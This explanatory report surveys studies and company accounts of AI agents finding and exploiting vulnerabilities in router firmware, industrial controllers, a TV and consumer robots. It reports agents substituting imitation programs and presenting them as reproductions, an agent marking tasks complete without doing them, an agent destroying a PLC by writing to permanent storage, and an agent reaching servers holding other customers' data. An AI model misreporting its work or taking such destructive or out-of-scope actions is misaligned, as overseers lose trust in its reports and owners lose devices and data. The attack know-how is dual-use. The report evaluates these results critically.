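Project Memoria shows how slow vendor disclosure and patching can be. Forescout identified 422 vendors whose products might be vulnerable. By the end of the project, 81 had issued advisories and 36 had confirmed that their products were affected. Ten of those 36 said they would not provide patches. Finding flaws faster does little to shorten this process, and it could increase the number of flaws waiting for vendors to address them.

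Sugue reports that the compiled software in the study cost about six times as much to analyse as source code and took twice as long. The extra model fees are affordable, but validation is a greater concern because firmware is hard to emulate. The average of 15 minutes per candidate may not hold for a batch of proprietary firmware images.

Testing on the physical hardware avoids that difficulty but can destroy the device. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a Forescout experiment on industrial controllers in which this happened.

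## What have agents found in firmware images and test systems, without a real device?

In most published studies of agents and connected devices, the agents work on an ordinary computer with either a firmware image or a test system that imitates a device. No device can be damaged, and researchers can repeat a test dozens of times. But the results depend heavily on which image or test system the researchers chose, and on how much information the agents had about it at the start.

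### Searching firmware images

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FIRMHIVE, an agent system that examines firmware images without running them. An image can hold more than a thousand files, and one flaw may involve several of them, such as a settings page, a script and a compiled program. A single agent working through them all eventually loses track of earlier findings, because a model can only consider a limited amount of text at once.

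FIRMHIVE's agents can create further agents. The first agent lists the top-level folders, picks the relevant ones and hands each to a new agent, which does the same with subfolders and files. An agent examining a compiled program can create others to follow data from one function to the next. Each new agent starts with an empty memory and one narrow job, and returns its result to the agent that created it. Agents that examine files also write their findings to a shared store, so one can connect a weakness in a library with a program that passes outside data to it. The search for vulnerabilities used a median of 248 agents per firmware image.

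The researchers used 49 images of Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda products, from a public collection that dates from 2020. The agents received an image and a short instruction, with no list of known flaws. There were five tasks, and the averages per image were as follows:

| Task | Candidate findings | Hours | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find stored passwords and other secrets | 10.3 | 0.6 | 2.00 |
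| List outside components and their versions | 28.5 | 1.4 | 5.66 |
| Trace stored settings to risky functions | 12.1 | 0.8 | 5.03 |
| Trace web requests to risky functions | 8.2 | 0.9 | 1.55 |
| Find complete, exploitable vulnerabilities | 36.8 | 2.3 | 17.43 |

(Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes text, and model fees depend on their number.)

The study's main result comes from the last task, where FIRMHIVE produced 1,802 "alerts", which this report calls candidate findings. Two conventional firmware scanners, Mango and SaTC, produced 1,109 and 644 on the same task. Much of FIRMHIVE's lead comes from flaws the scanners don't cover, such as mistakes in web pages and scripts. For the two kinds of flaw that Mango covers, FIRMHIVE reported 1,206 alerts, only 9% more than Mango.

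Zhang and colleagues also tried four simpler agent designs with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. These averaged between one and two candidates per image, but they also did far less work. The plain single agent stopped after about 47 steps, while FIRMHIVE took about 5,000. FIRMHIVE's longer runs therefore probably explain a good part of the difference in candidates found.

The study has no human baseline. Its claim that FIRMHIVE approaches "the analytical capability of experienced firmware security experts" rests on comparisons with scanners and other agents. Nobody timed a specialist on any of the five tasks, so the 2.3 hours cannot be used to calculate a speed-up over specialists.

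### How reliable is the 71%?

The researchers estimated precision from a random sample of 200 candidates that FIRMHIVE had classified as real. They judged 142 of them (71%) to be exploitable by someone already connected to the device with a valid login, and 42 to be false. The paper does not explain the other 16, so the share would rise to 79% if all of those were real. The margin of sampling error is about six percentage points either way.

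If 71% of the 1,802 candidates are real, the total is about 1,280 vulnerabilities. The paper's summary overstates this by calling all 1,802 "vulnerabilities". It also doesn't separate new flaws from published ones, and many must already be published because researchers have studied this collection for years. The researchers judged the sample by examining files and code and report no test on a physical product.

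FIRMHIVE also rejected real flaws. In a second sample, 26 of 100 rejected candidates were real. The agents opened about 80 files per image in the vulnerability search, out of about 1,300 on average. Many of the unopened files are surely harmless pictures and text, but nobody has measured what the agents missed there.

After a 2.3-hour run, people still have a lot of checking to do. At 15 minutes per candidate, the average in Forescout's study of network software, checking the 37 candidates from one image would take about nine hours. At that rate, all 49 images would take 450 hours, or 11 weeks for one specialist.

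### Running the firmware as well as reading it

*FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached higher precision by combining agents with fuzzing. It first runs a device's web service under emulation and feeds it varied input, recording where outside data enters the program. An agent then reads the code from those points to see whether the data can reach a risky operation, and another agent drafts an input that should trigger the suspected flaw.

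This division of work suits both methods. In six sample images, fuzzing reached about 90% of the places where data entered but only 25% of the risky operations, because the programs checked settings or formats in between. An agent can read the code beyond such a check and work out what would satisfy it.

FirmAgent reported 200 candidate flaws in 14 commercial firmware images. Of these, 182 were real, a precision of 91%, which is about what Lbath and colleagues expect of an expert. Of the real flaws, 140 were previously unknown. The agents had no source code or list of flaws. Unlike Zhang's team, the researchers tried the results on physical devices after the agents had finished. The agents' tests worked unchanged for 167 of the flaws, and a person had to adjust them for the other 15.

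Both systems used DeepSeek models, so a much stronger model is unlikely to explain the gap between 71% and 91%. FirmAgent's checking explains some of the gap. When Ji and colleagues removed the steps that cleaned up the recovered code and rechecked candidate flaws, false findings rose from 18 to 60. FirmAgent also had an easier job, because it looked for only two kinds of flaw, in one service per device, and the researchers chose images they could emulate. They acknowledge that their emulation software often fails, especially on newer firmware.

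FirmAgent spent one hour on each image, while HermeScan, the best conventional scanner tested, needed about eight minutes. HermeScan reported 215 candidates, of which 71 were real. At 15 minutes per candidate, a person would need about 54 hours to check HermeScan's results and 50 hours to check FirmAgent's. FirmAgent's list contains more than twice as many real flaws and takes slightly less time to check, which matters far more than the extra computing time. The study compared FirmAgent only with other tools and did not time experts finding the same flaws.

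### What happens when nobody prepares the image

FIRMHIVE and FirmAgent both started with a firmware image, but *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the public identifier of a known vulnerability and an instruction to reproduce it. The agents had to find out which product was affected, download the right firmware, unpack it, get the vulnerable program running and trigger the flaw. Five models each made three attempts at 30 vulnerabilities in commercial devices, mostly home routers, for a total of 450 runs. The agents could search the web, where they could find advisories and often demonstrations of the flaw.

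He et al. counted a success only if the agent triggered the flaw in the real program from the manufacturer's firmware. Agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts for eight (5.3%) of the 150 combinations of vulnerability and model. The best model, GLM-5.2, succeeded on five of its 30 vulnerabilities.

In the most common failure, which occurred in 204 runs (45.3%), the agent wrote a small program containing the same kind of mistake and demonstrated the flaw in that program. The reports were often coherent and included convincing evidence of a crash, but the manufacturer's software had never run. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable and built an imitation. In the remaining run, it tried the manufacturer's download site and found the file.

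The substitution rate matters for every other result in this area. A client who reads only an agent's report could easily mistake such an imitation for a confirmed finding, and a scoring method that accepts any working demonstration would count it as one.

In 93 other runs, the agent found the right program but could not get it to run, usually because stored settings or parts of the hardware were missing. In 75 it didn't obtain the correct firmware, and in 36 it failed to unpack the image properly. The agents averaged 13.9 points out of 15 for collecting facts about the vulnerability, but only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the service running.

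In *ReproBench*, ten of the 16 successful runs used emulation, and four of those ran programs from D-Link and Tenda routers after the agent had supplied substitutes for the missing parts. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that success is possible only when the device has the same type of processor as the host computer.

These results look very different from those of Hong and colleagues, whose agents brought 19 of 21 images to a working web page. Hong's team supplied the images, built their system for that one job, and counted a page that responded properly as success. He and colleagues used a general coding agent and required it to complete the whole chain. Agents seem to emulate firmware fairly well with preparation and badly without it. The five models were all available by June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

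### Newer models, with maintainers as judges

In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the code of roots of trust, which are small chips, or parts of larger ones, that check whether a machine's software is genuine before it runs. The agents had the source code of three open-source projects, the design documents, the projects' own test software and a short description of the likely threats. A tester with a camera's firmware image has almost none of this, so the study shows what agents can do under good conditions.

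The MJOLNIR study also has the most careful scoring of the firmware studies. On the main target, three people who maintain the software judged the findings without knowing which system had produced them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, all 24 of MJOLNIR's findings counted as real, compared with 78.6% for the best single agent using the same model. Across three models and six targets, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown. The number of distinct flaws may be lower, because 37 of the 64 came from repeated runs on the same code and the researchers did not remove duplicates. They ran all the tests in simulation rather than on a chip.

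MacDonald and colleagues tested what share of known flaws MJOLNIR could find, using 34 that developers had fixed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the repairs. With access to source code, MJOLNIR found ten (29%) using Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 (50%) using the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

Some of the misses were avoidable. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents initially found 18 of the 34 flaws, but the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight of those. FIRMHIVE's rejected candidates also show that a stricter filter saves people time but discards real vulnerabilities. Repeated runs can recover some of the missed flaws. Over five runs on the main target, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one run.

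More than one maintainer judged 56 of the findings, and they agreed 51% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. One rejected 32 of the 56 and another only 15, largely because they differed over whether a missing safeguard counts as a flaw if an attacker can't exploit it on its own. The researchers settled the 26 disputes themselves and accepted 20 as real. Without the disputed findings, MJOLNIR's precision would still have been 100%, but on 18 findings instead of 24.

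This disagreement makes precision figures from different studies hard to compare. FIRMHIVE's 71% came from its own developers, who counted a finding as correct only if it had a usable attack path. Maintainers who count missing safeguards might have reached a higher figure, and a stricter reviewer a lower one.

### Deliberately vulnerable test systems

In other studies, agents attacked a running target. *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on IoTGoat, router firmware that OWASP deliberately filled with common flaws for people to practise on. The firmware ran in one virtual machine (a simulated computer), the agents ran in a second, and a third acted as an ordinary user. One agent scanned the target and planned the attacks, and another carried them out. Both used ChatGPT 5.1.

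The researchers ran each of ten scenarios 20 times. Success meant a specific, visible result, such as retrieving planted personal data or making a service unavailable. The agents succeeded in 189 of the 200 runs (94.5%). They also succeeded in 58 of 60 runs across three further scenarios on Metasploitable2, an older practice system that wasn't designed to represent IoT devices. The combined total was 247 of 260 runs (95.0%).

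Average times on IoTGoat ranged from 13 seconds to 2 minutes 19 seconds, and only one scenario, which involved guessing a password, averaged more than two minutes. The model's reasoning took up most of the time. The study includes no human times for comparison.

In seven of the 13 failures, the model refused to produce the instructions. In five, the agent failed to correct errors in commands, and in one the model made something up. None came from failing to find a vulnerability, which is unsurprising because the agents started with the target's address, a description of the available tools and information about which attacks depended on others. The system also matched each piece of software on the target with a public catalogue of known flaws and ready-made attack programs. It did not test any commercial products.

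The model also apparently had information about the exercise beyond the scan results. In one published output, the agent chose among several candidate programs by referring to "the IoTGoat challenge" for that component, although the scan results it received mentioned no such challenge. IoTGoat has been public since 2019, and people have published walkthroughs of its flaws, so the solutions may have been in the model's training data.

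Every scenario also contains an exploitable flaw, as a competition puzzle does. An agent that always assumes there is a flaw is therefore always right, so the test cannot measure how many false alarms that assumption would cause on a well-made product.

A 95% success rate on IoTGoat shows that an agent can operate standard security tools, use the result of one step in the next and recognise when an attack has worked. These abilities are useful for confirming known flaws, which are plentiful in commercial firmware. The rate doesn't indicate what share of the vulnerabilities in a new router an agent would find.

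Emulated commercial firmware is a step closer to a real product. CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes agents that took over emulated Netgear routers and IP cameras without help, in some cases through default passwords. Default passwords are a common weakness, but also the first thing a human tester would try.

### Small controllers and industrial protocols

ElZemity and colleagues used their system APIOT to give agents the protocol work on industrial microcontrollers that experts otherwise do by hand. The firmware ran on Zephyr, a very small operating system for such chips, although the paper calls the targets "bare-metal", a term for devices without an operating system. The researchers had made the firmware vulnerable on purpose. Their test network could emulate only one of these microcontrollers at a time, so when a test needed several, simple programs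 stood in for the others.

In each run, the agent had to find the devices, attack them, block the attack and confirm that the block worked. A successful attack usually meant crashing the device. The "patch" was a rule that filtered network traffic, so the flaw stayed in the firmware.

The headline success rate of 90.0% comes from 63 successes in 70 main runs with one model, MiniMax M2.5. The paper's summary could give the impression that this rate covers all 290 runs, but the rate across all 290 is nearly the same, at 89%. Median times for successful runs ranged from 3 to 8.5 minutes, again with no human times for comparison.

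The agent failed in seven of ten runs with CoAP, a lightweight protocol for small devices, on a network where the target sat behind two intermediate devices. These were the only failures in the main runs. The agent typically crashed the first device, then returned several empty replies when it had to plan a route to the next, and the system stopped the run. With Modbus, it succeeded in all ten runs on the same network.

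Another 150 runs compared five models. The table shows successes out of ten. The task involving MQTT, a protocol for passing messages between devices, required several steps in the right order.

| Model | CoAP, with hints | CoAP, without hints | MQTT, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
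| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 failed every MQTT run in the same way. It explored the network two or three times, marked the job complete and stopped without sending any MQTT messages. In a real assessment, a report from such a run could be mistaken for one from a completed test that found no vulnerabilities.

The column without hints is the most informative about unfamiliar devices, and 44 successes out of 50 is a strong result. However, these agents had help that a tester would not have. The test network had a status service that listed its devices, so finding them took little effort. The system also kept a memory between sessions, and ElZemity and colleagues do not establish how much that contributed. They did not test physical chips or commercial firmware, which may check incoming messages more carefully.

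The APIOT paper also tested the value of supervision, using fixed rules that block repeated actions, make the agent check whether an attack has worked, and move it on when it gets stuck. With the rules, all 30 runs succeeded, compared with 27 of 30 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The effect on the agent's behaviour was clearer. In every run without the rules, the agent carried on at least once after an attack without checking the result, and in 20 of them it got into a loop of repeated actions. A practice target is easy to reset after a crash, but the same habits could ruin a real device when a client has supplied only one or two.

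### Which stages of an assessment do these results cover?

The evidence is strongest for static analysis. FIRMHIVE and FirmAgent found large numbers of real flaws in commercial images, and tests on physical devices confirmed FirmAgent's findings. Speed is harder to judge because none of these studies timed an expert on the same work.

Agents can often get firmware running in an emulator when people supply a suitable image and a specialised system. But they usually fail when they have to obtain and emulate the firmware themselves, and nearly half the time they produce an imitation instead. Someone therefore has to check which program ran before accepting a finding.

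VEXAIoT and APIOT cover a small part of testing on the device. Their agents send messages to a network service and read the replies, and only on targets with planted or published flaws. Agents in these studies were not asked to examine a Bluetooth pairing, a phone app or the contacts on a circuit board, or to report which parts of a product they had found to be sound. They also did no scoping.

A firmware image also lacks the data that the factory and the owner later store on the device, such as its own keys, passwords and settings. An agent with only a camera's firmware image can read the code that loads an encryption key, but it may not be able to tell whether every camera of that model left the factory with the same key.

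## What happened when agents worked with real devices?

An agent with access to a physical device can test its ideas on the product itself instead of an emulated copy. Since late 2025, security companies and independent researchers have published several accounts of this work on devices including a refrigeration controller, a television and a robotic lawnmower. In all the detailed accounts, a person guided the agent at some point.

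The accounts cover two tasks, reproduction and discovery. In reproduction, the agent has to find a vulnerability that is already public, so somebody knows the answer and can tell when the agent goes wrong. In discovery, it has to find a flaw that nobody has described to it. A manufacturer may well want a reproduction, for example to learn whether a published flaw affects its own product, but reproduction times are a poor guide to how long an agent would need on a product with no published flaws.

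### Known flaws in two controllers

Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment, had found three vulnerabilities in a Danfoss controller that manages supermarket refrigeration. In October 2026, after attacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, it tested how quickly and cheaply an agent could reproduce the vulnerabilities. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) reports that the agent went from the first analysis to a working attack on a controller in Claroty's laboratory in about 28 minutes, for about $6 in model fees.

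The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It started with the three flaws' public identifiers and general types, some analysis tools, and the firmware, which anyone could download unencrypted from Danfoss's website. Claroty had published some details of its research earlier in the year but did not give them to the agent.

The agent reproduced two of the flaws, then confidently followed a wrong approach to the third, a login bypass. A researcher redirected it and connected it to Ghidra, a reverse-engineering program, so it could examine selected parts of the controller's 67-megabyte main application. With that help, the agent reproduced the third flaw and combined it with another to fully take over the controller.

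Claroty's team had already discovered the flaw, so the researcher could quickly recognise and correct the agent's wrong explanation. A tester who didn't know the answer might have followed the agent for hours or concluded that the login was sound. Zaltzman doesn't state whether the 28 minutes include the time the researcher spent noticing the mistake and setting up Ghidra, or how long the original research took. Even if the original research time were known, a speed-up ratio would compare reproducing a known flaw with discovering it.

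Claroty's result looks far better than those in *ReproBench*, where agents also began with public identifiers and nearly always failed. Claroty's agent had the firmware and a working controller, so it could skip the steps that caused most of the trouble in *ReproBench*.

In September 2026, Forescout published a much slower and more expensive experiment on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs machinery. Its researchers wanted an agent to adapt their working attack on one PLC from the company WAGO to a similar model, which a security advisory had already listed as vulnerable. They gave the agent the existing attack, the second model's firmware and a real PLC running that firmware.

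The work needed an expert throughout. When the researchers first asked the agent to locate the flaw, it found a different bug. A manual review suggested this might be a separate, previously unknown vulnerability, and the team set it aside for later. In another session, the agent traced the program incorrectly and produced an attack that didn't work, though its notes helped in the next session. The agent then crashed the PLC, but gaining control of it was much harder.

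Several sessions reached the model's context limit before anyone understood the problem. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the larger Opus 4.6, showed it where the flaw was in the program and told it to ask for help when unsure. They then worked through individual functions with it. Once they had overcome the main obstacle, the agent produced two harmless demonstrations of control within 12 minutes.

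The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Neither figure includes the earlier sessions or the researcher's hours. The fees work out to about $412 per million output tokens, far above normal model prices, so most of the money probably went to rereading a very long session. An agent that works on a difficult problem over several days can therefore cost much more than the amount of output would lead one to expect.

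Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI. That would mean AI slowed the work, giving a speed-up ratio below 1, but nobody tested this. No other company in these cases acknowledges this possibility about its own experiment.

Forescout's final stage cost about 90 times as much as Claroty's whole test and took 18 times as long. The choice of model doesn't explain much of the difference, since both experiments began with Sonnet 4.6 and Forescout later moved to a stronger model. The kind of flaw probably matters more. Claroty's flaws involved the login and the way the controller handled commands, while Forescout's involved memory, where an attack depends on the exact layout of one firmware version. Forescout's researchers also had no debugger to see what was happening inside the PLC. With so much variation between flaws, an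 average time for "industrial controllers" would be meaningless.

### Taking over a television from its browser

In April 2026, the security firm Calif, in partnership with OpenAI, published *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026), which describes a test of OpenAI's coding agent Codex on a Samsung television. The researchers had already broken into the television's web browser, which gave them limited access. Codex had to get from there to full control of the device.

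Codex started with the source code that Samsung had released for that family of firmware, a computer for building programs, and a way around Samsung's block on unsigned software, but the researchers did not tell it which part of the software to examine. They asked it to find a flaw and confirm that the flaw was present on the actual television and reachable from the browser.

Codex settled on a group of hardware drivers and found one that gave ordinary programs far too much access to the television's memory. It confirmed the flaw on memory that it could safely change, then took full control. Codex chose the target and method itself, and it worked in much the same order as a careful human tester would.

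Codex needed the researchers' help, though. It mixed up the television with the computer used to control it, asked the researchers to do work it could have done itself, and at one point froze the television. Phan writes that the agent would have gone off track without immediate correction. The account shows what the agent could do with help, but it cannot support any claim about speed because it gives no time, cost or number of prompts.

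It is also unclear whether the flaw was new. The instructions allowed Codex to use publicly known vulnerabilities, and an anonymous reader commented on Calif's blog that the problem was fixed in 2020 and an update is available. The comment is weak evidence, but the post includes neither a public identifier for the flaw nor a response from Samsung. If the comment is right, Codex found an old flaw without being told about it. That is harder than Claroty's reproduction, which began with identifiers, but the vulnerability would not be new.

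### Five devices on one desk

*Everything I own, owned* gives the most detailed record of effort. In it, a security professional describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to work on five computer accessories, and reports the agent's working time and the number of messages typed for each device.

| Device | Agent's working time | Prompts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | Recording light stays off under modified firmware |
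| Monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | No effective protection against modified firmware |
| Microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | Hidden command interface with very weak access control |
| Video capture adapter | 1.5 hours | 10 | No protection on updates; working update tool |
| Wi-Fi lamp | 2.4 hours | 10 | A way past the signature check on updates |

The agent usually started with the firmware, the manufacturer's update program and a device connected to the computer. For the microphone, it had to find the firmware through the manufacturer's Windows software. The author asked it to document each device thoroughly, including how updates worked, whether the device checked them and whether it had hidden functions.

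These goals are closer to those of a product assessment than to a search for one serious flaw. The author learned how well each device was protected against forged updates, which a manufacturer also has to know. Only the lamp had meaningful protection, and the agent found a way to bypass it from the same Wi-Fi network. The author confirmed this by installing firmware with a small, harmless change.

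In total, the agent worked for 13 hours and received 98 prompts, or one every eight minutes. Some prompts only told it to continue. The author left it to examine the video capture adapter overnight and woke up to a finished analysis and a working update tool, although that project used ten prompts altogether.

The 13 hours exclude long idle periods, and the project took two weeks of evenings. The author didn't record their own hours. At an assumed three minutes each to read the result and reply, the 98 prompts would have taken nearly five hours, not counting any tests on the devices. An expert working without an agent might have needed weeks for all five devices, but nobody measured that.

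The accuracy of the work is hard to judge. The author describes the agent's documents and scripts as "generated-slop", although most of them passed tests on the real hardware. The account does not list the candidate findings, so readers cannot calculate precision. The author shared the results with the manufacturers but reports no replies.

In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it had intentionally avoided training the model, Opus 5, on cybersecurity tasks. It said Opus 5 was still nearly as good as its Mythos 5 model at finding vulnerabilities, but well behind at exploiting them. This weakness hardly mattered on most of the five devices because they had so little protection. The lamp was a better test, and the agent succeeded with about four prompts per hour of work, the lowest rate of the five. A product with several layers of protection would be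 a harder test than the lamp.

### Projects led by a person

AI played a smaller part in some other discoveries. *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025) describes what began as a researcher's weekend project on a home camera that costs less than €20. He found the encrypted firmware on an open TP-Link server and had an AI model search earlier research, which led to a public tool that could decrypt it. Other models then located the programs that handled video and settings, explained what their functions did and replaced meaningless names in the recovered code with descriptive ones.

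The researcher chose which leads to follow and judged the results, so this was expert-led testing with AI tools. It found four flaws and an encryption key stored in the firmware, which anyone with a copy of that firmware can extract. TP-Link later published an advisory covering three of the flaws. No manufacturer has confirmed any of the other discoveries described here as clearly.

The project also shows that faster discovery can make little difference to a camera's owner. The researcher reported the flaws in July 2025 and published them 150 days later, when TP-Link had still not released its promised fix. The advisory appeared the next day. If an agent had found the same flaws in an hour, the advisory would have appeared at most a few days earlier.

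How much AI helped is even harder to determine in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025). The organisers of this hacking contest credited ChatGPT with helping a team break into a smart-home hub using three flaws, one of which someone else had also found. The team finished with 45 seconds left, but nobody measured how long it would have needed without ChatGPT.

Nozomi Networks' *Firmware Archaeology Toolset*, published in November 2026, presents AI-assisted tools for examining firmware. The company, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks, reports that its researchers used the tools to get from encrypted firmware to a chain of flaws that lets an attacker run code on the target without any user action. Encrypted firmware is a harder starting point than a file the agent can read immediately, which is what Claroty's agent had. However, "AI-assisted" can describe anything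 from explaining a single function to running most of an investigation, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent can do by itself.

### Three robots and an estimated 33 hours

The largest set of findings comes from Alias Robotics, which developed the CAI agent framework. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested CAI on three consumer robots: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window cleaner. This is the only one of these studies to compare the agent's time with a figure for experts.

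CAI received only the name of each product, less information than the agents in any of the other detailed cases had. It looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and tried to demonstrate the flaws it found. The paper's summary calls this automated discovery, but according to its methods section, a human operator guided the work and intervened when tests reached the manufacturers' servers.

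Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report 38 vulnerabilities: nine in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. They rated 30 of them high or critical in severity. Many were elementary, such as wireless connections that accepted commands from anyone nearby and a server that still used its default password. The researchers acknowledge that the main weaknesses were unsophisticated and reflected a lack of attention to security. A competent human tester would probably have found many of the vulnerabilities early.

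At least four of the 38 findings are unconfirmed. Two exoskeleton findings come from reading recovered code, without a working demonstration. One window cleaner finding is a data leak that appeared once and could not be repeated. Another is a debugging connection that the researchers assumed was unlocked because that is the chip's usual setting. If the other 34 findings are all real, precision is 89%, but the research team itself judged whether they were real.

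The total also depends on how the findings are divided. Two entries for the lawnmower concern its unencrypted messages, and two for the exoskeleton concern its failure to check who is sending commands. A reviewer could reasonably merge each pair. At least one flaw in the lawnmower's outdated software was already public, so not every finding was new.

Two of the window cleaner's findings concern data protection. CAI tried 18 likely addresses on the cloud service for functions that let users see, export or delete their data or manage their consent. All 18 were missing, and the researchers rated this a high-severity finding. But a company can offer these functions at another address or handle requests by e-mail, so the result is a useful lead for a person to follow up but doesn't establish that users have no way to exercise their rights.

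The researchers chose not to apply for public identifiers for any of the 38 flaws, and Hypershell declined to receive vulnerability reports, so there is little outside confirmation. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a later paper that describes a test of the same lawnmower with CAI, attributes all 38 flaws to the lawnmower, but the original inventory lists only nine for the lawnmower.

CAI took about seven hours in total, compared with an "estimated 33 effective hours" for expert-led assessments of the same robots. That is a speed-up of 4.7 times, and the paper reports a range of three to five times for the individual robots. The times are approximate and were not controlled measurements. CAI's time includes validating most, but not all, of the vulnerabilities.

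The paper gives a clear source for only part of its expert baseline, a human-led assessment of the exoskeleton that an independent team completed in about five hours. The researchers describe the team's results as similar to the AI's. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a direct comparison, but the paper doesn't give the team's size or experience or list its findings, so readers can't check how similar the results were.

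If those five hours are included in the 33, the lawnmower and window cleaner account for the other 28. The researchers don't explain who did that work or how they estimated the time. If the five-hour exercise is also the baseline for the exoskeleton's ratio, a three- to fivefold speed-up means the agent took between one hour and one hour 40 minutes. Saving three or four hours on one device is useful, but the researchers write in the paper's summary that the vulnerabilities would previously have taken months to find, which implies a much larger change.

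The same work cannot take both months and 33 hours. Three months of full-time work would be about 480 hours, which would raise the ratio from 4.7 to almost 70. The 33-hour figure is more believable because it is at least partly based on an actual assessment and because the flaws were so simple.

The ratio of 4.7 could still understate the saving in human effort. The researchers note that several specialists would share an expert-led assessment, so it would take more than 33 person-hours. Three specialists working throughout would spend 99 person-hours, 14 times as many as one operator who watched CAI for all seven hours. But the paper doesn't report how long its operators spent guiding the agent, checking findings and preparing the robots. The researchers also suggest that three agents could work on the robots in parallel and finish in about three hours, although human teams could divide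 the robots between them too.

Some of the most serious findings were in systems outside the robots. CAI used passwords from the lawnmower, and another that the manufacturer had never changed, to reach a server with 267 connected robots. For the exoskeleton, the researchers gained access to a company mailbox with an estimated 3,300 support e-mails and retrieved the 20 most recent. They contacted the manufacturers after the tests to report the flaws. A testing firm would need permission before accessing systems that hold other customers' data, and the seven hours don't include time to negotiate it.

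Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a security product for robots, and the paper argues that robots need a version of that product with AI agents. The findings may still be right, but an independent repeat of the comparison would be much stronger evidence.

### Damage to the devices

Forescout reported the clearest case of damage. After the agent had adapted the attack, the researchers asked it to turn the result into software that could control the PLC remotely. The agent tried increasingly complex versions on the live device. One wrote to an area of memory connected to permanent storage, and the PLC never worked again.

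The agent was following its instructions when this happened. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking a wrong action on a physical system a more immediate danger than an agent deciding on its own to attack one. A debugger would probably have helped the agent understand its failed attempts, and better separation between software and hardware could have limited the damage. The $535.74 does not include the price of the PLC.

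The Samsung television froze and restarted many times during Calif's test, but it survived. The TP-Link camera crashed when its researcher tested two of the flaws, and after at least one crash somebody had to switch it off and on again. A researcher at a desk can deal with such crashes quickly, but they take up more of a person's time when an agent is meant to run overnight, because the agent has to stop until somebody restarts the device.

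In the work on computer accessories, the author at first told the agent to interact with the devices only in ways that changed nothing. The agent installed modified firmware later, when the author asked it to. It also identified what to change in the monitor's firmware to remove an annoying message, but the author has not installed the modified version because the monitor was expensive, so the change remains untested.

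The robots could injure someone or break. The exoskeleton's motors act on a person's legs, and the window cleaner could fall if its suction stopped. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used harmless test data to check whether the window cleaner accepted unauthorised updates. They did not confirm one suspected error in the exoskeleton's motor control. A complete assessment would need a safe way to test such a flaw, perhaps with the motors disconnected from anything they could move.

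These accounts cover 12 products, apart from the smart-home hub and Nozomi's target, and record one destroyed device. That is far too few to estimate a rate of damage, and researchers may be less likely to write about a project that ended with a broken device and no findings. It would still be sensible to have an agent ask for approval before writing to permanent storage, although waiting for a person would slow the work.

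### How much the cases can be compared

The table brings the main cases together. Dashes mark unknown figures.

| Target | Supplied at the start | Human steering | Time | Model fees | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration controller (reproduction) | Public identifiers, firmware, tools, lab device | Redirection on one of three flaws | 28 minutes | $6 | All three flaws reproduced |
| WAGO PLC (reproduction) | Attack on a similar model, firmware, PLC | Heavy throughout | 8 hours 32 minutes for the final stage | $535.74 for the final stage | Attack adapted; PLC later destroyed |
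| Samsung television (discovery) | Access to the browser, source code, helper programs | Repeated corrections | – | – | Full control through a flaw that may not be new |
| Five computer accessories (discovery) | Usually firmware and update program; connected device | 98 prompts | 13 hours of agent work | – | Weak protection in all five; one change untested |
| Three robots (discovery) | Product names and the robots | Operator involved throughout | About 7 hours | – | 38 reported flaws, at least four unconfirmed |
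| TP-Link camera (discovery) | Camera; researcher obtained the firmware | Researcher led the work | Began as a weekend project | – | Four flaws, three in TP-Link's advisory |
| Nozomi Networks' target (discovery) | Encrypted firmware | Researchers with AI-assisted tools | – | – | A working chain of flaws |

The times in the table measure different things. Claroty counted from the first analysis to a working attack, Forescout counted only the last stage, and the times for the accessory projects exclude idle periods. Ranking the agents by these times would make little sense, even if they had all worked on the same device.

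Each case is also a single success. VEXAIoT's developers ran each of their simulated attacks 20 times, but nobody reports repeating any of these projects from the beginning. A second attempt on the refrigeration controller might have needed no correction or failed on all three flaws. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether 28 minutes is a typical time.

The people who published the results chose which devices to test and which projects to describe. *Everything I own, owned* mentions several other devices without documenting them, and reports serious flaws in two. People are unlikely to write a blog post about an agent that spends a day on a well-designed product and finds nothing. These accounts therefore cannot show how often agents succeed on an ordinary device.

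The people who ran the tests had security experience, so they knew what to ask for, recognised implausible answers and could supply a missing tool. The robot study concludes that anyone with access to AI tools can now do such work, but no one without security experience took part. Supporting that conclusion would require a trial with novices.

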